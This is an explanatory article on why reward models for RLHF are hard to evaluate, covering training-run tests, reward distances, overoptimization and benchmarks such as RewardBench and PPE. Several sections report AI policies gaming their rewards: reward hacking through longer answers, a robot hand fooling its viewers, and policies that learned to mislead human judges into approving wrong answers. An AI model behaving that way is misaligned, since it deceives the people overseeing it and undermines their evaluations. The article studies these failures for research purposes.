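# Why reward models for RLHF are hard to evaluate

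## Reward models and the problem stated in 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good response but most people can tell which of two responses is better. Human judges cannot read every response a model produces during training, so a learned reward model stands in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score that should reflect how much people would prefer that response. The language model in training, known as the policy, then learns to produce responses that score highly.

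The idea comes from revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn a person's goals from their choices. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the present form in 2017, and by 2023 RLHF had become the main way to fine-tune chatbots such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. This history is from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of what can go wrong with the method. One paragraph of the survey discusses how to tell whether a reward model is good.

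For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that marks an answer right or wrong. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) regard these checkers as a complement to RLHF, because no such checker exists for helpfulness, safety or tone.

### How RLHF works

The process starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on example responses that people wrote. Three steps follow.

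The first step is to collect preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one labeled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

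The second step fits the reward model to the pairs. The standard approach borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and dividing through gives a probability that depends only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

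$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first response about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training lowers the average of the following loss over all the pairs:

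$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the response the annotator chose scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

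Adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference predicted by this formula unchanged, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

The third step trains the policy to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from where it started. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early application of RLHF to language models, used this reward:

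$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is its starting point and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the policy now produces ten times as often as it did at the start loses about $2.3\beta$ in reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are more trustworthy.

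Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for this step. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced the method and clipped the ratio between new and old probabilities, so that a very large change in one update brings no extra gain.

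Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without any further training. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The objective with the KL penalty has a known best solution, in which a response's reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, so developers can put the policy's log-ratios directly into the Bradley–Terry loss.

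### Accuracy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model on its own by its accuracy, which is the share of test items on which it gives the better response the highest score. The items are normally preference pairs held back from training, so random guessing gets 50% of them right. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, regardless of the size of the gap.

Because annotators disagree, a reward model is unlikely to match their labels perfectly, and it is not obvious that it should. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with the human labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

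In a finer test, the researchers had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. The reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit also shortened the summary, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model was biased towards longer summaries, which was hard to see from the overall figure.

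### The 2023 argument about evaluation

Casper and colleagues treat evaluation in section 3.2.3 of their survey, and the argument there has four parts.

Casper and colleagues start with the true reward, meaning the quantity people want maximised. Sometimes it is available, as in a simulated task where the programmer wrote the scoring rule, and they cite several methods for comparing the learned reward with it. But people mostly turn to reward modelling because they cannot write the true reward down, and in those cases, they conclude, direct evaluation is impossible. Wen and colleagues (2024) raise the same difficulty in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, noting that the methods for comparing reward functions assume access to something that may not be available in RLHF.

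Developers were already reporting accuracy on held-out pairs, a practice Casper and colleagues leave out of that paragraph, so "impossible" is a strong word. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which appeared a few months later, lists direct evaluation of the reward model alongside evaluation of the policy and recommends doing both. Casper and colleagues are still right in the strict sense, because held-out accuracy compares the reward model with more labels from annotators, and those labels are not the true reward. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and Liu and colleagues warn that good accuracy on existing pairs does not guarantee good results once a policy is trained to get high scores.

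The remaining option is to evaluate the reward model indirectly, by training a policy with it and judging the policy's responses. Casper and colleagues' second point is that the evaluation then depends on a training process that is "inherently expensive and noisy". Stiennon and colleagues needed roughly 320 GPU-days to train one 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which is small by later standards.

Their third point concerns the other choices in a training run, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of compute. A policy may turn out badly because of the reward model or because of a setting such as the learning rate. Casper and colleagues write that nobody knew how far an evaluation of a reward model would still hold if these choices changed, or which choices mattered most. Experiments could in principle answer both questions.

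The fourth point is that the people who judge the finished policy supply the same kind of signal that trained the reward model, human approval. A mistake in that signal therefore affects both training and evaluation, so the evaluation misses it. Elsewhere in the survey, Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand instead learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, because they could not tell the difference on the screen. If the same viewers had graded the final behaviour from the same renderings, they would presumably have approved it, and the reward model would have passed too.

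How closely the two signals match depends on the developer. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also brought in a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. Steps like these can expose the quirks of particular annotators or instructions, but not errors that most people would make.

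### "Tractable" and "fundamental"

Casper and colleagues sort every problem in their survey into one of two classes. A tractable problem is one that developers could reasonably address within RLHF by improving their methods. A fundamental problem is one so substantial that overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". Developers must either avoid a fundamental problem by not using RLHF or compensate for it with other safety measures. (The printed text has a slip here, to the effect that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". A "not" is evidently missing: Casper (2023), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, wrote that such problems "cannot fully be solved".)

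So a problem can count as tractable even if it is hard or expensive to address and has no complete solution. The survey's example is careless mistakes by annotators, which better working conditions and quality checks reduce, although no one will ever eliminate them. The authors call the distinction "soft" and some of their classifications marginal.

The survey classes the evaluation of reward models as tractable, the only one of its five reward-model problems to get that label. Two of the fundamental problems concern misspecification, the mismatch between what people value and what a reward function can express. The first is that one person's preferences shift with context in ways that a single function of prompt and response captures poorly. The second is that different people want different things. The survey cites agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known RLHF projects, and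 notes that when a single reward model treats such disagreement as noise, the majority's preferences prevail.

The other two problems concern what happens after fitting. Many different reward functions can fit the same preference data, even an infinite amount of it, so a reward model may learn the wrong one even if every label is correct. Training a policy hard against an imperfect reward model tends to produce reward hacking, in which the score rises but the outcome people wanted does not improve. For instance, without a KL penalty, language models in RLHF often drift into nonsensical text. Casper and colleagues also cite theoretical work finding that, in complex environments, proxies that can't be hacked are very rare.

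It is odd that evaluation is classified differently from these four. An appendix gives the reasoning for each classification, and its single sentence on evaluation says that developers can address the problem by "performing thorough and expensive evaluations". That is a fair answer to the second and third points, since more runs average out noise and runs under varied settings would show which settings matter. But it doesn't address the main complaint, which was that evaluation costs too much.

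The sentence offers very little on the other two points. No amount of spending makes the true reward observable, and if a population has no single reward function, it is unclear what a thorough evaluation would measure the reward model against. The shared signal is even harder to reconcile with the label. Casper and colleagues classify humans' inability to judge performance on difficult tasks well as a fundamental problem, citing a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. If that limit is fundamental when people label the training data, it should be equally fundamental when they grade the result. The 2023 verdict is probably best read as covering cost, noise and sensitivity to settings, with Casper and colleagues not applying it separately to the rest.

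From 2024, researchers built benchmarks meant to predict, without a training run, how a reward model will perform. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) still call the full training run the gold standard, but justify their benchmark on the grounds that such a run is "prohibitively expensive".

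## Testing a reward model by training a policy with it

### When the true reward is known

Researchers would rather compare the learned reward with the true one directly than judge it by a training run. They can do this in a game or a simulated maze, but even there the numerical difference between the two functions is misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues observe in *STARC* (2023). Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a function that is numerically far from the original but ranks all policies the same way. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

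*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It applies to tasks with many steps, where the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the current state, the action and the next state. EPIC ignores two changes to the reward function that never alter which policy is best. One is multiplying it by a positive number. The other is potential shaping, which gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the policy doesn't control.

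To remove the shaping, EPIC converts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Two functions that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. The researcher then samples a set of transitions, calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions on that sample, and converts it into a distance:

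$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret, the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned function instead of the best policy for the true one. The constants in the bound are large, so it is useful mainly when the distance is very small.

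Measuring the distance between two reward functions doesn't require training a policy, and it can catch mistakes that training would miss. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on it goes to A, as the user wants, so training doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the same function leads the policy to C, the worst of the three.

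Gleave and colleagues also tested the distance by training policies in a simulated maze. Two learned reward functions with distances of 0.026 and 0.057 from the true reward produced policies that scored −5.47 and −5.57, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.404 and 0.894, produced policies that scored −27.3 and −30.7.

The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues built a trick reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. On transitions from an expert policy, which never goes near that spot, the distance was almost zero. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour it was 0.397, and a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Training a policy has the same weakness, because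 it tests the reward only in the situations that the policy visits.

Later work found other faults in EPIC. Its standard form needs rewards for transitions that may be physically impossible. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) objected in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function is inaccurate on such transitions because they are far from its training data. Skalse and colleagues noted that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies, while real training usually stops short of the optimum. The distances they proposed give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, but only for a specified environment.

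All of these methods need values from both reward functions. For a chatbot that receives one score per response, the equivalent would be to subtract each prompt's average and correlate the two sets of scores. In RLHF, the true reward's scores are unavailable. For such cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned reward models with one another and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This is weak evidence if the models learned from the same labels, because they may share the same mistake.

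### One policy per reward model

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues ran the indirect test with real users to check Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark they were building. Cost limited them to nine reward models, and they chose popular ones that had done well on an earlier benchmark, RewardBench.

They then assembled 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and the rest came from tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they would train, wrote 16 responses to each prompt.

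Each reward model scored all 128,000 responses, and its scores were used to build a separate set of 8,000 preference pairs. The chosen response was the one with the highest score for its prompt. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking, the same position for every reward model. One DPO run on each set produced nine policies with the same starting point, prompts, candidate responses and training procedure. Any difference between the policies therefore had to come from the reward model or from noise.

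For six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, seeing the models' names only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 comparisons per model, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the votes gave scores with 95% intervals of about ±10 points.

| Reward model used for training | Its parameters | Arena score of the policy | Change from the base model |
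|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 billion | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene | 8 billion | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 1204 | +26 |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 1189 | +11 |
| *None (the base model, before DPO)* | – | 1178 | – |
| Skywork (Llama version) | 8 billion | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork (Gemma version) | 27 billion | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 1173 | −5 |
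| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 1172 | −6 |

On the Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the 44 points between the best and worst policies mean that users would pick the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored at or just below the base model, well within the intervals, so the votes detected no improvement from training with those reward models, even though they were well regarded. Larger reward models also did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and the one trained with InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model finished 31 points behind the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter version.

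With intervals that wide, the experiment separates the top four from the bottom four but can't rank the members of either group. Halving the width of the intervals would take roughly four times as many votes. The intervals also cover only the noise from voting. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, so their experiment doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different random seed. Gleave and colleagues averaged nine runs per reward function, which is practical in a toy maze. At commercial scale, training against a reward model or an AI judge can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

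DPO also makes this a fairly easy test for reward models, because they only scored responses that the base model had already written, not responses that the policy wrote during training. The policy therefore had little opportunity to find responses that a reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model, and they limit their results to this base model and this algorithm.

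### A gold reward model in place of people

When a policy does find such responses, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. To see where this begins, researchers have to judge the policy many times during training, which takes far more votes than they can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward.

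Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score throughout.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence depends only on N and equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ grows slowly: it is about 1.35 at N = 16 and 2.4 at N = 1,000. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

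$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls the early gains and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends back down. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

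These curves matter for evaluation because which of two reward models is better can depend on how long the optimization lasts. For example, under best-of-N sampling, a hypothetical model A might have $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.2$, while a hypothetical model B has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| $d$ | Approximate N | True reward with A | True reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
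| 2 | 150 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A leads below $d = 2$ and B leads above it. A researcher who compared them at N = 16 would choose A, which would be the wrong choice if the developer then optimized much harder. Real reward models need not cross like this. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, so the reward model with the smaller $\beta$ stayed ahead beyond $d = 1$. But those reward models were all trained on the same gold labels, and there is no particular reason to expect a similar $\alpha$ across models that different developers trained on different data.

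The experiments also partly answer Casper and colleagues' question about which settings affect an evaluation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so policy size had little effect on when the score began to fall. The choice of algorithm mattered a lot. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a crossing at $d = 2$ in a best-of-N test doesn't show where the two models would cross under PPO. Gao and colleagues found the two algorithms easier to compare by the reward model's own score.

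The drawback of this method is that it treats the gold reward model as correct by definition. If the gold model overrates long answers, a small model with the same bias counts as accurate, and a policy that exploits the bias counts as improved.

### Errors that the judges share

Human judges can create the same blind spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for it in tasks with known answers, where approval and correctness can differ. (This Wen is not the first author of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) One task was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. The researchers trained policies on these tasks with PPO, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

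Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. One of the reward models had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, the same kind of judgment that determined the results of Frick and colleagues' experiment. After training with this reward model, people accepted 70.2% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 46.7%. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the reward model worked.

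Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and published serious objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model didn't receive the story at all. The policy could therefore only learn to sound right. They reran the story task with the Arena-based reward model, a newer language model and the full text, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

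Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies also truncate text in training. They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check a long document either.

The critique makes the original study poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading policies, but it matters less for evaluation. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, did not repeat the human study, and accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Whatever led the policy to write wrong answers, the judges did approve more of them. The danger is greatest where neither the reward model nor the judge can check the answer, because collecting more votes there would make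 the verdict more precise without correcting it.

### The test in 2026

Researchers still train one policy per reward model. In *EnGRICH* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues developed a way to train reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. They compared their reward model with three alternatives built on the same 12-billion-parameter language model. They used each of the four to train a fresh copy of a small Qwen model for 100 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

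Three of the four reward models appeared useful on one benchmark but not on the other. All four policies improved on Arena-Hard, where GPT-5.5 judged responses in place of human voters, from the starting model's 15.2 to between 18.9 and 21.4. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the policy trained with EnGRICH's reward model improved from 84.8 to 87.1, while the other three fell slightly below the starting score.

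An AI judge makes the test much cheaper, but its preferences may overlap with the reward model's, as human judges' preferences can. Li and colleagues also report results for only one training length and give no confidence intervals. Their reward model already had the highest average score across seven reward-model benchmarks, 70.3 against 67.4 for the runner-up, and they trained the policies to see whether that advantage would carry over to policy training.

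## Benchmarks of ranked responses and how well they predict training results

A reward-model benchmark replaces the training run with a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more responses that the benchmark's builders have sorted into better and worse. The reward model scores the responses, and the result is its accuracy. Nobody trains a policy, so the test needs very little compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test takes about 8 minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each of the paper's PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs.

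Using a benchmark instead of a training run is only useful if the benchmark score predicts what the run would have shown. To check this, researchers measure the benchmark accuracy of several reward models, train a policy with each one, and calculate the correlation between accuracy and policy performance. A correlation of 1 means that plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a negative value means that reward models with higher accuracy tend to produce worse policies.

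The correlation between benchmark scores and training results depends heavily on which reward models the researchers include. If these range from useless to excellent, almost any sensible benchmark will show a high correlation. The correlation can be much lower among reward models that are all fairly good, which are the ones a developer normally chooses between.

### RewardBench

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench*, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in March 2024. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response. Many of the pairs come from two existing chatbot tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and the team checked their labels by hand. Others pair a correct program with a buggy one, or a refusal with an answer to a request that a model should (or shouldn't)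 refuse.

Three of the top five models at launch were policies trained with DPO. Such a policy can also serve as a reward model, because the log-ratio in the DPO objective acts as a score.

Malik and colleagues, who built a later benchmark, point out that RewardBench reuses prompts and responses from tests that developers also run on finished policies, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. Frick and colleagues, who built another, object to rejected responses made by damaging good ones, because a policy in training makes different mistakes.

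Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of nine reward models and the Arena results of the corresponding DPO policies. They had picked the reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and with so few models in such a narrow range, chance could easily produce a negative correlation. The result is good evidence that RewardBench could not guide a choice among the leading reward models of 2024, but weak evidence that higher scores predicted worse policies.

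Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that the reward models they trained themselves scored more consistently across the old and new versions of RewardBench than other developers' models did, and they interpreted this as a possible sign of such tuning.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later report on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, is milder. It calls RewardBench a useful proxy overall but notes that a higher score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard result. The reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward scores by writing longer answers. Those trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept their answer lengths much more stable and had the best Arena-Hard results.

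### PPE

PPE, the benchmark that Frick and colleagues built, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, written by 20 leading chatbots to prompts in more than 121 languages. Each pair is labeled with a single vote by one of 6,120 ordinary users, and even the most accurate reward model in the main comparison, the larger Athene model, agreed with only 66.6% of these votes.

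The second part tests correctness. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, and had one of four language models write 32 responses to each. An automatic checker marked every response right or wrong. They then dropped most prompts on which nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong, which left 2,555 prompts. The wrong answers are mistakes the models made naturally, and they often look very similar to the right ones.

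With 32 responses per prompt, the researchers can also simulate best-of-N sampling. They let the reward model choose from 1 response, then 2, and so on up to 32, and plot how often the chosen response is correct. A good reward model's curve keeps rising. On the coding prompts, many curves turned down, which is a form of overoptimization that occurs without any training. It happens because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly.

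Frick and colleagues then compared the scores with the Arena results of their nine policies. Plain accuracy on the human-labelled pairs was the best predictor. They reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the results. Measures of how well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the results. A reward model can get that ranking right by recognising which chatbots are generally better, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers from the same policy.

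They also tried judging each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt, such as hard prompts or coding, instead of by its average. The correlation for accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80, which they attribute to a policy's ability to exploit any area where the reward model is weak. A gain that small from nine policies means little by itself, but the correlation rose for nearly every metric they tried.

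The correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it rests on nine data points, which give a usual 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared seven metrics in seven categories of prompt against the same nine results, and the best of that many combinations will tend to look better than it would on fresh data. The human labels and the outcome they were used to predict both came from Chatbot Arena votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the results for the style of the responses, the correlations for the human-labelled part fell slightly, while those for correctness did not change.

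The figure also covers only DPO and one base model. The best-of-32 curves tracked the results less closely than accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues suggest they might be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues, most of them also at Ai2, tried to make a harder test from new material. About 70% of their 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and they checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations.

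| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | How the team checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Checking programs, then by hand |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Majority vote among model answers, then by hand |
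| Safety | 450 | Handles a possibly harmful request properly | Written rubrics, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | Checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | By hand |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones for each prompt, so random guessing gets 25%. The final score is the plain average of the six domains, which gives the 102 Ties prompts as much weight as the 495 Focus prompts.

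Ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and score the correct answers similarly. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1.0. It does well because the gap between the worst correct answer and the wrong one is 1.5, while the gap between the two correct answers is only 0.5. If "red" scored 5.0 instead, the gap between "red" and "green" would be larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on those scores would be rewarded more for choosing "red" over "green" than for choosing "green" over a wrong answer.

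The responses come from 20 models because using only one or two sources would give some reward models an unfair advantage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were trained from.

Reward models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one. The highest score Malik and colleagues list is 84.1, from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. In 2026, *Open Rubric System* reported 90.7 for a method in which a large language model compares responses using criteria adapted to each pair. The method's weakest domain was still precise instruction following, at 73.5. The Skywork model remains competitive. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), it scored more than ten points higher than two generative reward models with four times as many parameters.

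### From benchmark score to best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested the predictions of their benchmark, RewardBench 2, in two ways. The first used best-of-N sampling. A language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models was then evaluated on the responses it scored highest. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

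That is a strong result from a large sample, but the 113 reward models varied widely in quality. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The high correlation is not very surprising, because in both the benchmark and best-of-N sampling the reward model picks from existing responses, and no policy is learning to exploit its mistakes.

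In the second test, Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from the same Tulu model each time. They measured the policies on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1 on these tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately trained on reversed labels.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
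|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
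| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models in the first eight rows have benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, a range that most developers would consider large. Their PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7, in an order that doesn't match the benchmark's, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight. The ninth row has a benchmark score of 49.8. Across all nine, the correlation is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group.

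The three spoiled reward models scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. Adding them to the other nine raises the correlation to about 0.88. The benchmark reliably identifies bad reward models, but it didn't distinguish at all among the decent ones.

Any decent reward model may be good enough for this policy, or the nine tasks may be too insensitive to show the improvement a better one brings. Malik and colleagues may also have narrowed the differences by reporting the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs under several settings, because a policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak.

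### The lineage effect

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct have the highest benchmark scores in the table and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they produced some of the worst policies when used for PPO. The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model reached 54.5, barely above the starting model's 54.1 and below a policy trained with one of the deliberately spoiled reward models.

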